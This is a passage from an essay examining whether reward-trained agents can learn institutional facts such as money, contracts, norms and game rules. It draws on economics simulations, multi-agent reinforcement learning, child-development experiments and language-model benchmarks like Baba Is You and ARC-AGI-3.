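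A status representation would help the agent in world B adapt when the fine is removed. If it tracked valid orders and fines separately, it could infer that an unsigned order was now worth 4 without needing 16 trials. But the original rewards would give it no reason to form the representation that fits world B rather than the one that fits world A. The network that predicted valid moves in Craftax learned to do so from labels that the game supplied. The representation view is therefore plausible here, but only with richer observations or more varied goals.

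Sceptics have a weaker case on validity than on duty. An agent can learn from a delivery or a rejection notice whether an order was valid or void, and it doesn't need reasons independent of reward to do so. The duty to sign is harder to learn. Once the fine is removed, a reward maximiser stops signing, just as it would if the office had repealed the rule. It might still discover the duty by reading the rules or hearing colleagues complain, but it would then be learning from language or other people's behaviour. Even if it learned of the duty, it might give it no weight.

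Supporters of the institutional view argue that the agent does not need to know which world it is in, because it signs its orders in both. This is reasonable while the arrangements stay the same. When they change, it matters how much the institution's software reports. A program that rejects an order as void can return the reason, as Copperhollow's did, or only a −1. Reasons help only an agent that can use them, and Copperhollow's original agents ignored theirs. A mask reports nothing, because it prevents the agent from attempting anything invalid, and the agents in Craftax that had relied on one were helpless without it.

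## Money, contracts and sanctions among reward-trained agents

When the agent bought office supplies, its suppliers and the law decided whether an unsigned order was valid, and the agent had no say. On the incentive view, reward learners should also be able to create institutions such as money. Sceptics doubt that reward maximisers could even sustain one by themselves. Researchers can test both claims by putting reward learners together without people and observing what they accept, pay for and punish. The results depend heavily on how much of the institution the designer had already built.

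### An economy without barter

Money is the best-studied case because economists already had a precise model of it. In 1989 Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright described an economy with three goods and three types of agent:

| Type | Eats | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 1 | Good 2 |
| 2 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
| 3 | Good 3 | Good 1 |

An agent can store one unit of one good. In each period, agents are paired at random, and the two in a pair swap goods if both offer to. Each agent then decides whether to eat what it holds. If it eats, it immediately produces a new unit of its own good. Storing a good has a cost in every period, lowest for good 1 and highest for good 3.

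When agents hold only what they have just produced, no two of them can both get what they want from a swap. For example, a type 1 agent has the good that type 2 eats, but type 2 has only good 3 to offer, which type 1 does not eat. Some agent has to accept a good in order to trade it later, and a good that agents accept for this reason is a medium of exchange.

In what Kiyotaki and Wright call the fundamental equilibrium, type 2 agents swap good 3 for good 1 when they meet type 3, then swap good 1 for good 2 when they meet type 1. In the speculative equilibrium, type 1 agents also swap good 2 for good 3. Good 3 costs more to store, but they accept it because type 3 agents will always take it.

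Whether speculation pays is a matter of arithmetic. In the fundamental equilibrium, a type 1 agent holding good 2 can get good 1 only from a type 2 agent that happens to have some. A third of its partners are of type 2, and they hold good 1 half the time, so its chance is 1/6 per period. With good 3 in store, it could get good 1 from any type 3 agent, a chance of 1/3. Accepting good 3 therefore adds 1/6 to its chance of a meal. If a meal is worth *u* and storing goods 2 and 3 costs *s*₂ and *s*₃, a patient agent should speculate when

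*u*/6 > *s*₃ − *s*₂

Suppose *s*₂ is 1 and *s*₃ is 20, a difference of 19. A meal worth 100 makes the left side 16.7, so the agent should refuse good 3. A meal worth 500 makes it 83.3, so the agent should accept. If all the type 1 agents speculate, the advantage shrinks because type 2 agents hold good 1 more often. For the meal worth 500, the left side then falls to about 69 under the formula in *Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000), still well above 19.

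### Rules that pay one another

Kiyotaki and Wright assumed rational agents who knew their own preferences and the costs of storage. In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) replaced them with learners that started out knowing neither. The 50 agents of each type learned through a classifier system, an early form of reinforcement learning invented by John Holland.

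A classifier system is a list of if-then rules, each with a score called its strength. One rule might be "if I hold good 2 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade". Another might be "whatever I hold, eat it". In the simplest version, each type has 72 rules for trading and 12 for eating, which cover every possible policy. When several rules fit the situation, the agent follows the strongest one.

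The difficulty is that trading brings no reward by itself. Only eating does, so the system has to pass some of the credit back. The eating rule that acts receives the reward and pays a share of its strength to the trading rule that acted just before it. That trading rule pays a share of its own strength to the previous period's eating rule. Leaving aside some details of timing, a rule with strength *S* changes as follows after it acts:

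*S* ← *S* + (1/*n*)[income − (1 + *b*)*S*]

Here *n* is the number of times the rule has acted, and *b* is the share it passes on. This resembles the update in the land game, with a step size that shrinks as *n* grows.

Suppose a meal is worth 100 to a type 1 agent. After eating good 1, the agent produces good 2, and storing it subtracts 1 from the reward, so the eating rule earns 99. With *b* at 0.5, the eating rule's strength settles near 99/1.5 = 66, and it passes about 33 to the rule that traded for good 1. The trading rule gives up 5% of its strength, so it settles near 33/1.05, about 31. A later reconstruction with published code, QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, found strengths of 66.2 and 30.0 after 1,000 periods.

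All 50 agents of each type share one set of rules, so the economy has 150 traders but only three learners. Three learners have far fewer habits to coordinate than 150 would. Marimon and colleagues shared the rules to save computing time, and were unsure whether this would speed up learning or slow it down.

### Accepting something worthless

The main experiments used four economies:

| Economy | Value of a meal | Storage costs of goods 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted pattern | What the learners did |
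|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0.1, 1, 20 | Fundamental | Fundamental |
| A2 | 500 | 0.1, 1, 20 | Speculative | Held goods as in the fundamental pattern |
| B (types produce different goods) | 100 | 1, 4, 9 | Either | Looked speculative at period 500, close to fundamental by period 1,000 |
| C (adds a worthless object) | 100 | 9, 14, 29 | Fundamental, with the object also circulating | Close to the prediction |

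By the end, type 2 agents in A1 held good 1 for 50.6% of the time, compared with a predicted 50%. No designer had told them that good 1 was worth accepting, and it was useful to them only in later trades.

In A2, type 1 agents should have held good 3 about 29% of the time but never did. They were willing to accept it, but their rule for deciding whether to eat was too general to distinguish between goods, so they ate good 3, got nothing from it, and produced good 2 again. They could not learn good 3's value in trade because they never kept it long enough.

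Economy C is the most relevant to the question of institutional facts. It contains a fourth object that no agent benefits from eating. Storing it costs nothing, but it takes up an agent's only storage space. Economists call such an object fiat money if it circulates. Marimon and colleagues gave one unit each to 48 of the 150 agents and did not allow any agent to eat it.

Agents could neither destroy the object nor make more of it, so 32% of them would hold it whatever they learned. Evidence that it works as money has to come from trades in which agents both accept the object and spend it. Acceptance alone isn't enough, because a type 2 agent saves 29 per period by swapping good 3 for anything that is free to store. By period 1,250, under each type's strongest rules, agents gave up the object only for the good they ate. Types 1 and 2 also accepted it for the goods they produced. In the last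 ten periods, type 1 agents sold good 2 for it at a frequency of 6.6% per period, compared with a predicted 7.9%.

Type 3 agents should have taken the object in exchange for good 1, but their strongest rule was to refuse it. Marimon and colleagues list this as one of two departures from the prediction, each with a frequency of only 0.002 in the last ten periods. They report a more important limit in a footnote. Economy C did not converge when they gave it the storage costs of economy A, probably because good 1, which then cost only 0.1 to store, was too good a substitute. The learners came to use a worthless object as money where it had a large practical advantage over every alternative.

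The designers supplied the object, made it free to store and banned agents from eating it. They also supplied something like property, since goods could change hands only when both agents agreed. But the object was money only because the agents' rules led them to accept it from one another, not because the program made it money. That is enough on the incentive view, which holds that money is whatever people have an incentive to acquire for exchange. Searle would presumably answer that nobody in this economy regards the object as money. The agents have rules such as "if I hold good 2 and my partner holds the object, offer to trade", and nothing in those rules represents a medium of exchange.

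### What later runs found

QuantEcon closely reproduced the result for A1, with no holding more than 3 percentage points from the prediction. It also found no speculation in A2. In economy B, the early speculative phase ended within 50 periods, so its length seems to depend on how the program is written.

The result for fiat money was less clear. Agents of all three types accepted the object and spent it. But by then type 1 agents would trade good 2 for anything, including good 3, and type 2 and type 3 agents would trade good 1 for anything, so their willingness to accept money proves little. They were more selective about what they would take in exchange for the money, and type 2 agents would give it up only for good 2. This is better evidence that the object had acquired a value in exchange.

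Some trades in these economies had no purpose. In a larger economy with five goods, a type 1 agent might swap good 3 for good 5, which has a much higher storage cost, eat it for no benefit and produce good 3 again. The agent ended up where it started, so its rewards didn't discourage the trade. In QuantEcon's run, about a third of the trades brought the agent neither the good it benefits from eating nor one with a lower storage cost.

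The starting rules also mattered. Besides the complete lists of rules, Marimon and colleagues tried random starting lists and used a genetic algorithm to combine strong rules into new ones. QuantEcon warns that such runs sometimes never produce the rules needed for the fundamental equilibrium, and the economy settles into a state with little trade. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour*, a DeepMind paper discussed below, gives a general reason for this. Reward can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has produced something close to it, and an exchange requires two agents to do so at once.

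People, like classifier systems, often fail to speculate. Duffy reports laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers traded goods, under conditions where type 1 players should always have accepted good 3. They offered to do so 23% of the time in the first half of a session and 37% in the second. A simulation with simple learners, based on how the volunteers had behaved, produced 19% and 32%. When Duffy changed the mix of types so that type 1 agents met type 3 agents more often, the simulated figures rose to 40% and 67%, and new experiments with people gave roughly similar results.

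Other learning methods found the speculative equilibrium. In work that Marimon and colleagues cite, Marimon and Miller applied a genetic algorithm to whole strategies, and 25 of 30 runs of A2 ended in speculation. Duffy describes a study by Başçı in which classifier systems speculated in up to 89% of runs, but only when storing good 3 cost little more than storing good 2 and some agents imitated strategies that had done well across the population. So which good becomes money depends on how the agents explore as well as on their payoffs. In the land game, too, the payoffs alone did not determine the rule.

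A more recent notebook, *Money as a Medium of Exchange*, replaces the classifier systems with small neural networks and a tree search modelled on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. During training, the search simulates future periods before each decision. In A2, type 1 agents ended up spending 36% of the time holding good 3. The notebook concludes that looking ahead had led them to the speculative equilibrium, but the learned policies suggest otherwise. A type 1 agent with good 2 would accept good 3 with a probability of 0.31, but good 1, the only good it eats, with a probability of 0.10. An agent in equilibrium would not refuse its own food 90% of the time. The result also comes from a single run, with between 3 and 10 trades per period among 150 agents.

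In economy C, the number of units of the object fixed in advance the share of agents who held it, so the 32% share doesn't show that money had emerged, although the notebook cites it as evidence. The agents' policies are some evidence that it had, because all three types would accept the object for the good they produced with a probability above 0.7, and would spend it on the good they ate with a probability of at least 0.5. But trade was also slow in this economy, at 8 to 15 swaps per period.

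### Bartering for goods that agents can eat

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) later asked whether deep reinforcement learners could discover trade in a much richer world. Their environment, Fruit Market, lets agents move around, produce fruit, make each other offers and eat. The agents began without knowing what their observations meant or that the other moving shapes had goals, whereas economics textbooks assume that a farmer with corn and a farmer with chickens already know how to trade.

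The agents learned to produce, exchange and eat fruit, and their prices mostly moved in the directions that supply and demand predict. When a fruit was abundant in one region and scarce in another, local prices diverged. Some agents then became merchants, buying the fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

This is strong evidence that reward can teach agents to exploit a market, including by working as merchants, a role nobody had written into the program. But it is weaker evidence about institutional facts than economy C, even though the agents are far more sophisticated. An apple is useful whether or not anyone will accept it in exchange, so its price ultimately depends on its value as food. Johanson and colleagues also supplied the actions for making offers and tested how different bartering actions helped or hindered the emergence of trade, so the agents did not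 invent the form of exchange.

### Balances that record favours

In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (August 2026) returned to artificial money as a way to get AI agents with different abilities and costs to delegate tasks to each other. An agent may have little reason to accept a costly task unless it can expect something in return.

An agent that sees only the present situation cannot return a favour. In one example, agent A can give B a benefit of 1 by giving up 0.1 itself. Later, B can give A a benefit of 9 without giving up anything. If B knows what A did, B can commit to helping A only if A helped first. A then helps, and A expects 8.9 while B expects 6. If B's policy can depend only on the current state, which doesn't show A's choice, A's help makes no difference to what B does later. B can then expect only 5 in any equilibrium found.

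A complete history soon becomes too long to learn from, so Lu and colleagues propose money as a summary of it. Each agent has a balance, which is part of the state but not part of the reward. They tested this with two Q-learners, which, like the learner in the land game, store a value for each action in each state. The agents took turns over 20 steps. On its turn, an agent could help the other, which reduced its own reward by 1 and increased the other's by 100. After 5,000 episodes without money, neither agent ever helped, and both had a return of 0. With money, both helped at every opportunity. Each gained 100 ten times and lost 1 ten times, for a return of 990.

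The difference is impressive, but the agents had little left to work out. The designers' rule made payment count as buying help, and the agents learned to pay. Each began with one unit. Before A's turn, B could offer its unit for A's help, and if B paid, the contract required A to help. B therefore gained 100 at once by giving up a unit that didn't count toward its reward, and it got a unit back when A paid on the next turn. A never had to decide whether a unit was worth helping for. That decision is central in the Kiyotaki-Wright economy, where an agent has to accept something useless because of what it will buy.

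The paper's larger tests, in which a trained coordinator shared out school mathematics problems among three language models, did not use money. The trading game shows that balances can support cooperation when software enforces the bargain. The paper does not test whether agents would honour the bargain, or accept the currency, without that enforcement.

### Contracts that nobody can break

Lu and colleagues fixed the terms of the bargain in advance, but Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let the agents propose their own in *Get It in Writing*. A contract in their system is a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what happens.

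They explain it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players defect and get −2 each, although mutual cooperation would give each of them −1. Now suppose they have agreed that anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | −1 | −3 |
| **Defect, no contract** | 0 | −2 |
| **Cooperate, with contract** | −1 | −1.5 |
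| **Defect, with contract** | −1.5 | −2 |

The numbers are one player's payoffs. With the contract, cooperating is better in both columns. Selfish players should also sign the contract, because they can expect −1 with it and −2 without it.

To make this part of a learner's task, Christoffersen and colleagues add two stages before the game. One agent proposes a contract θ, and then every agent accepts or declines. If all accept, the game begins in the state (*s*₀, θ), where *s*₀ is the ordinary starting state. If anyone declines, it begins in (*s*₀, 0), with no contract. From then on, the rewards are

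*R′*((*s*, θ), *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + θ(*s*, *a*)

where *a* lists everyone's actions and the payments in θ add up to zero.

The transition to (*s*₀, θ) is a constitutive rule in almost exactly Searle's form, since unanimous acceptance counts as a contract's being in force. The state then records that status separately from the acceptances that created it and the payments that follow from it. If all but one agent accept, their acceptance misfires, in J. L. Austin's sense, and there is no contract. The agents supply the terms and the consent, but the designers wrote the rule into the environment and gave the agents the contract's status as an input.

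Christoffersen and colleagues study games in which everyone sees the full state. They prove that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, the group gets the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium where no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. The result does not guarantee a fair division. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer can add a signing fee of nearly 1, and the other player will still do slightly better by accepting than by refusing and getting −2. As the fee approaches 1, the proposer's share approaches the whole benefit of the contract.

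The experiments used groups of 2, 4 and 8 deep reinforcement learners in five environments:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, in a version for any number of players.
- **Public Goods**, in which agents invest in a fund that grows by 20% and is then shared equally. With two agents, an investor gets back only 0.6 of each unit it puts in, so neither has a reason to invest alone.
- **Harvest**, in which agents share a limited common resource.
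- **Cleanup**, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing.
- **Emergency Merge**, a traffic problem.

In Cleanup, one agent can offer to pay another for each polluted square it cleans, and both gain because the apples are worth more than the payments. In complex environments such as Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with a procedure designed for contracts came close to the total reward of a single controller that chose everyone's actions, or exceeded it within the same training time. Standard deep reinforcement learning also came close to the best result in several environments once contracts were available.

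These agents learn to use contracts, but unlike ordinary contracts, theirs cannot be broken. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because the environment changes the rewards directly. An agent may still defect after signing, but it cannot avoid losing the 1.5. Signing changes the reward for defecting. The question of whether the agent also has an obligation does not arise, since nothing it could do would count as failing to meet one. This is the institutional view in a pure form, with the environment enforcing every contract without fail.

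### Sanctions that the agents apply

In other experiments, the agents do the punishing. Köster and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed reinforcement learners in a world with several kinds of berry. One kind was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating that the agents had trouble connecting the two. In some versions, this berry was taboo. Eating it left a mark on the agent, and others could earn a reward by punishing a marked agent. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness.

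Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, and the agents' returns improved further. With more offenders to punish, the agents learned to enforce the rules sooner, and being punished taught them to comply. Learners can therefore sustain a prohibition that has no basis in the physical effects of the act, but these agents did not create it. The designers decided which berries left a mark, and they rewarded agents for punishing the right targets. The mark works like a status, "offender", that the environment assigns without error and displays to everyone.

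In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that can learn norms without being punished themselves. The agents assume that most others are following some shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, and they infer the norms from what others do and avoid doing. A newcomer can learn an existing group's norms this way. Agents that start with different beliefs about the norms can also converge on a common set, including norms for managing shared resources and for compensating those who do work that benefits everyone.

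This comes closer to creating an institution, because the agents' expectations about each other hold the norms in place. It is less of a result about reward, because the designers gave the agents the idea that norms exist and a space of possible obligations and prohibitions, and the agents revise their beliefs by probability theory instead of learning habits from rewards. The norms they infer are also regulative, so an agent can work out that nobody picks the last apple without learning what makes an apple somebody's property.

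### What the agents grasped

None of these experiments gives clear evidence that reward alone taught agents to represent a status that the designers had not already supplied.

| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What the agents supplied | Sense of grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat money (Marimon and colleagues) | A worthless object and a system of voluntary swaps | Its acceptance as money | Conforming behaviour |
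| Barter (Johanson and colleagues) | Edible goods and ways to make offers | Prices and the merchants' role | Conforming behaviour |
| Balances (Lu and colleagues) | The currency, the price and compulsory performance | The decision to pay | Conforming behaviour, with the balance given as an input |
| Contracts (Christoffersen and colleagues) | The rule that makes a contract binding, and its enforcement | Terms and consent | Conforming behaviour, with the status given as an input |
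| Taboos (Köster and colleagues) | The taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing | Enforcement and avoidance | Conforming behaviour |
| Inferred norms (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan) | The assumption of shared norms and a space of possible ones | Which norms are in force | Explicit representation of regulative rules, by inference and not by reward |

The fiat money experiment is the strongest evidence that learners can create an institutional fact, although they needed very little understanding of such facts to do it. Each classifier rule refers to the object by its code. If the designers replaced the object with one that had a new code, the old rules would not apply to it, because nothing in the system represents "whatever is now money". So the incentive view is right that a population can keep a simple currency in use without any of its members having the concept of money. The sceptics' claim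 about whole populations is wrong for this kind of money, but it may still hold for institutions that depend on duties, since a holder of fiat money in economy C owes nothing to anybody.

Contracts and promises do depend on duties, but the experiments avoid the hard case by making default impossible. The game of Lu and colleagues could include it if the payer handed over its unit first and the other agent could then keep the unit without helping. Refusing would leave that agent's immediate reward 1 higher than helping would. During most of the game it might still help, if the payer would otherwise stop paying. But the learners can see which step they are on, and there is no trade after step 20, so a pure reward maximiser would take the last payment and do nothing. An agent that helped anyway might be giving weight to the bargain, or might only be carrying over a habit from the first 19 steps.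 To find out which, the designers would have to vary whether a payment had been made.

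## Whether learners cope with new cases and changed rules

The agents in the fiat money experiment would have had to learn to accept a new currency from scratch. On the representation view, an agent with a reusable stand-in for "money" could adapt much faster. Supporters of the incentive view can answer that a new rule brings new rewards, so any learner will adapt in time. Experiments can measure how much an agent has to relearn, and young children are a useful comparison.

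### A game called daxing

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught children games that the researchers had made up. In one version of "daxing", players used a half-red, half-blue block as a die. When it came up blue, a player could put a block into the matching hole in a Styrofoam wall. Before learning the game, the children had used the same blocks for ordinary building.

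After the child and an experimenter had played for a while, a puppet called Max joined them. In one condition Max said he would dax too, and in the other he said he would rather build. He then built with the blocks in both conditions. This was a mistake only if he was supposed to be daxing, so the researchers had varied the context C in "X counts as Y in context C" while keeping the physical act the same.

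The 24 children in this experiment were about three years old. The researchers counted protests in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", separately from plain commands, which might only show that the child preferred a different action. The children protested significantly more when Max had said he was daxing, whether or not commands were counted. Leaving aside stable differences between children, the condition accounted for 49% of the variation in normative protest, and 70% when commands were included. Another 24 children, aged about two, played a simpler version without the die. They also protested more when Max was making a mistake, but hardly ever in normative language.

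In an earlier experiment, the experimenter showed 48 children two ways to get a block into a gutter, pushing it with a bat or tilting the board. The experimenter either presented the bat as the way to dax and tilting as an accident, or presented both neutrally. When Max tilted the board, the three-year-olds used normative language more often if they had learned that tilting was a mistake. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) later used location as the context, so that an act was appropriate in one place and a mistake in another. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude from this line of research that children of two or three understand the constitutive rules of simple games.

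Nobody rewarded the children for protesting, and a single sentence from Max was enough to change their response. This is good evidence that three-year-olds judge what an act counts as by its context, but weaker evidence about institutions in general. Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that young children may understand how a game is played without understanding that its rules could have been different. They also point out that a game is more self-contained than property, which depends on many other legal and economic ideas.

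Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much protest can reveal about a child's grasp of norms, and *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the constitutive rules of games are not social norms at all. The second objection matters less here, because the question is about constitutive rules. But the protests are ambiguous, since "It does not go like this" could mean that Max has failed to dax or that he has daxed in a forbidden way.

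### Tokens that buy food

Other primates can learn to exchange tokens for food. In the 1930s John Wolfe trained chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that released grapes. They worked to get chips, and they learned to prefer chips that operated the machine to ones that didn't. Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs with people, and reported in 2006 that the monkeys bought more of a food when its price fell.

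The monkeys had clearly learned what a disc would bring, and they adjusted when the terms changed. But an animal could learn the same things about a lever that delivers food. The experimenters honoured every token, so the monkeys never had to keep a currency in use among themselves. Ordinary trading also doesn't show whether they had a general idea of payment. Experimenters could test this by teaching monkeys the prices of several foods in discs, replacing the discs with plastic rings, and showing them that a ring buys one of the foods at the old price. A monkey with a general idea of payment should then expect the other foods to keep their old prices too.

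The contrast between the children and the monkeys does not show that reward is the obstacle, because the children had language, a demonstration and a human partner. The experimenters also never gave the monkeys a chance to protest when someone else misused a token.

### What MuZero still had to be told

Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues presented MuZero, a DeepMind program, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). People often describe it as having mastered chess, shogi and Go without the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned moves with a perfect simulator of the game, whereas MuZero used a learned model trained to predict rewards, the value of a position, and the moves its search would select. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go.

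The designers still supplied a good deal:

- the actual position after each move, including whose turn it was
- a fixed list of possible moves, and which of them were legal in the actual position
- the result when the game ended
- a search method built for two players who take turns and want opposite results

MuZero lacked the rules for positions that arose only in its search. The search could include illegal moves in those positions and continue past checkmate. MuZero learned from the games it had played to give such moves a low probability.

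Software outside the agent therefore determined what counted as a legal move or a win, in keeping with the institutional view, and MuZero learned the consequences. Suppose the designers then made stalemate count as a win for the player who forces it. The pieces would look and move as before, but many endings that were draws would now be wins. MuZero would have to play more games and revise its estimates for each kind of ending, because it can learn such a rule only from results. A human player could read about the change and start looking for stalemates the same day.

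### Rules made of movable words

The puzzle game Baba Is You puts its rules on the board as word blocks. While the blocks DOOR, IS and WIN stand in a row, touching a door counts as winning. Pushing one of them out of line ends the rule. BABA IS YOU determines which object the player controls, and the player can change that too. Other rules are closer to physics, such as WALL IS STOP, which makes walls solid. *Baba is LLM* (2025) distinguishes between words merely mentioned on the board and words used as a rule. The blocks for a rule can lie on the board for the whole level without any effect, much as the words of a wedding have no effect in a rehearsal.

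Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024), in *Baba Is AI*, tested three language models that could read images on a simplified version of the game: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers explained in the prompt how the blocks worked and included ten solved examples, so the models did not have to discover this themselves. A model had to answer with a plan, such as breaking the rule WALL IS STOP, making the rule DOOR IS WIN and going to the door. Only an exact match with the one winning plan counted as correct.

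GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had to find the right object among irrelevant objects and words, but all three models did worse when an irrelevant rule was active. They also did poorly on puzzles that required both making and breaking a rule when the examples had covered each separately. On a set of harder puzzles that looked alike but had different solutions, accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 20%.

A model may also fail because of what it has learned about walls elsewhere. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, compared levels with familiar rules, levels with rules such as LAVA IS SAFE, and levels in which the rules had to change along the way. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 600 paired examples. The two examples in a pair had the same map but contradictory rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS, so the model could not work out the right answer from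 the map alone. The model wrote a program describing how the level worked, and an ordinary search program, rather than the model, used that description to choose the moves.

| Player | Familiar rules | Rules that defy expectations | Rules that change during the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% |
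| Small model with ordinary training | 88.9% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
| Small model with paired training | 93.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% |
| People who had watched a tutorial | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

The pairing added only 4 points on the familiar rules but about 15 on each of the other two groups. The small model also succeeded 72.4% of the time on new combinations of familiar words, such as WALL IS MELT, compared with 48.2% for a model ten times its size without this training. So one way to make a learner attend to a rule is to vary the rule while keeping everything else the same. Xu and colleagues did this by showing the model correct programs, but a designer could vary the rules in the same way when training by reward.

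Newer models have improved on the early results. Migdał and Grabowski, in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, report that in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the first introductory level of the original game. By August 2026, the four models tested in Migdał's (2026) *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* had each solved 14 of the 15 levels in the second stage, failing only on the same bonus level. A person who streamed the game on its release day did solve that level, and was about four times as fast as Claude Fable 5, the quickest model in the July test.

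The models often recognised the game, although the prompts never named it. Migdał and Grabowski had 522 winning runs checked for memorised solutions and found only one in which the model recalled a walkthrough. That walkthrough was for the wrong level. Some models remembered general hints about how the game works. These results are strong evidence that current models can follow a rule that changes what counts as winning, at least when the rule is written in front of them. They don't show that reward taught the models to do this, because the models had also learned from enormous amounts of text.

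### Discovering the rules of a new game

An agent that learns from reward alone has no written rules. In one text game from *DiG-bench* (2026), a Gemini model beat seven of eight levels when it was given the rules and two of eight when it had to discover them. This is only one game, but it suggests that written rules can make a task much easier.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a much larger test of discovery built by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The models learn from the prompt that they are playing a game and should try to win, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. The foundation considered including a game only if at least two out of ten ordinary people completed it.

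The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level score is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes 100 actions where people need 10 therefore scores 1%, which penalises trying everything in turn.

When the ARC-AGI-3 test appeared in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only its own visible notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).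 Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) explains that this run also used a special setup. The winning entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

In the setup that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a compact notation for objects, positions and plans. These results show that an artificial agent can work out unfamiliar rules by acting.

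It is less clear whether those rules are constitutive. Every game has a constitutive rule in a thin sense, because some arrangement of cells counts as completing the level. The games also have something like a void act, since an invalid action leaves the state unchanged. But the designers excluded language and cultural symbols, and restricted the games to basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and goal-directed agents. If touching a yellow cell makes a barrier disappear, the player can treat the cell as a key or a permit equally well. No act in such a game is valid but forbidden, and no player owes anything to another. ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. The test therefore measures how fast an agent learns a new set of rules, but not how it revises its knowledge of an institution when one definition changes.

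### Definitions in an invented law

Invented statutes are closer to institutional facts because they consist largely of definitions. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme wrote simple statutes that could not have been in GPT-3's training data, using nonsense words as legal terms. GPT-3 did poorly on straightforward questions about them, but it was a 2022 model, so this result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

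The method is still useful for checking whether a model applies a changed definition throughout a statute. Suppose a statute defines a "vorrel" as anyone who holds a blue card, and later sections give vorrels a vote, a locker and a duty to pay dues. An examiner can change "blue" to "green", leave the other sections alone, and ask about the votes, lockers and dues of both kinds of cardholder. A model that answers correctly about votes but still assigns lockers to holders of blue cards has updated one consequence and missed another. But because the model is given the definition, the test measures reasoning from a stated rule, which a model could do well without having learned a status from reward.

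### Rules for changing the rules

An institution can also change its own definitions, and whether it has succeeded depends on further constitutive rules. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker imagine a government of two, Ada and Bertrand. A vote by both for a change counts as changing the rule, provided that neither is a criminal. They first vote in a rule that anyone found guilty of a crime becomes a criminal. Bertrand is then found guilty, and when both vote to repeal the rule, the repeal has no effect because he is now a criminal.

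An agent that had learned from the first vote that two votes change a rule would get this wrong. The voting rule has not changed, but the first vote created a way to become a criminal, so a later verdict could take away the government's power to make rules.

King and colleagues count a rule change as legal if a rule authorises it in a context consistent with the change itself. This condition matters most for retroactive changes. Checking one means replaying the institution's history from the start with the change in place, and asking whether the rule would still have authorised it. Suppose a parliament votes to abolish its power to remove rules, effective from the institution's start. In the replayed history it never had that power, so the abolition fails and parliament keeps the power.

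A retroactive change that succeeds can undo other changes. If a monarch decrees that all fences must be white, and parliament later retroactively removes the monarch's power to make laws, the decree about fences is undone too. Even a simple replacement can succeed only in part. In one case, a government tries to retroactively replace a tax rule with an older, stricter one, but is not allowed to make any change that would criminalise people in the past. Removing the current rule meets this condition but restoring the old one does not, so the country ends up with no tax rule.

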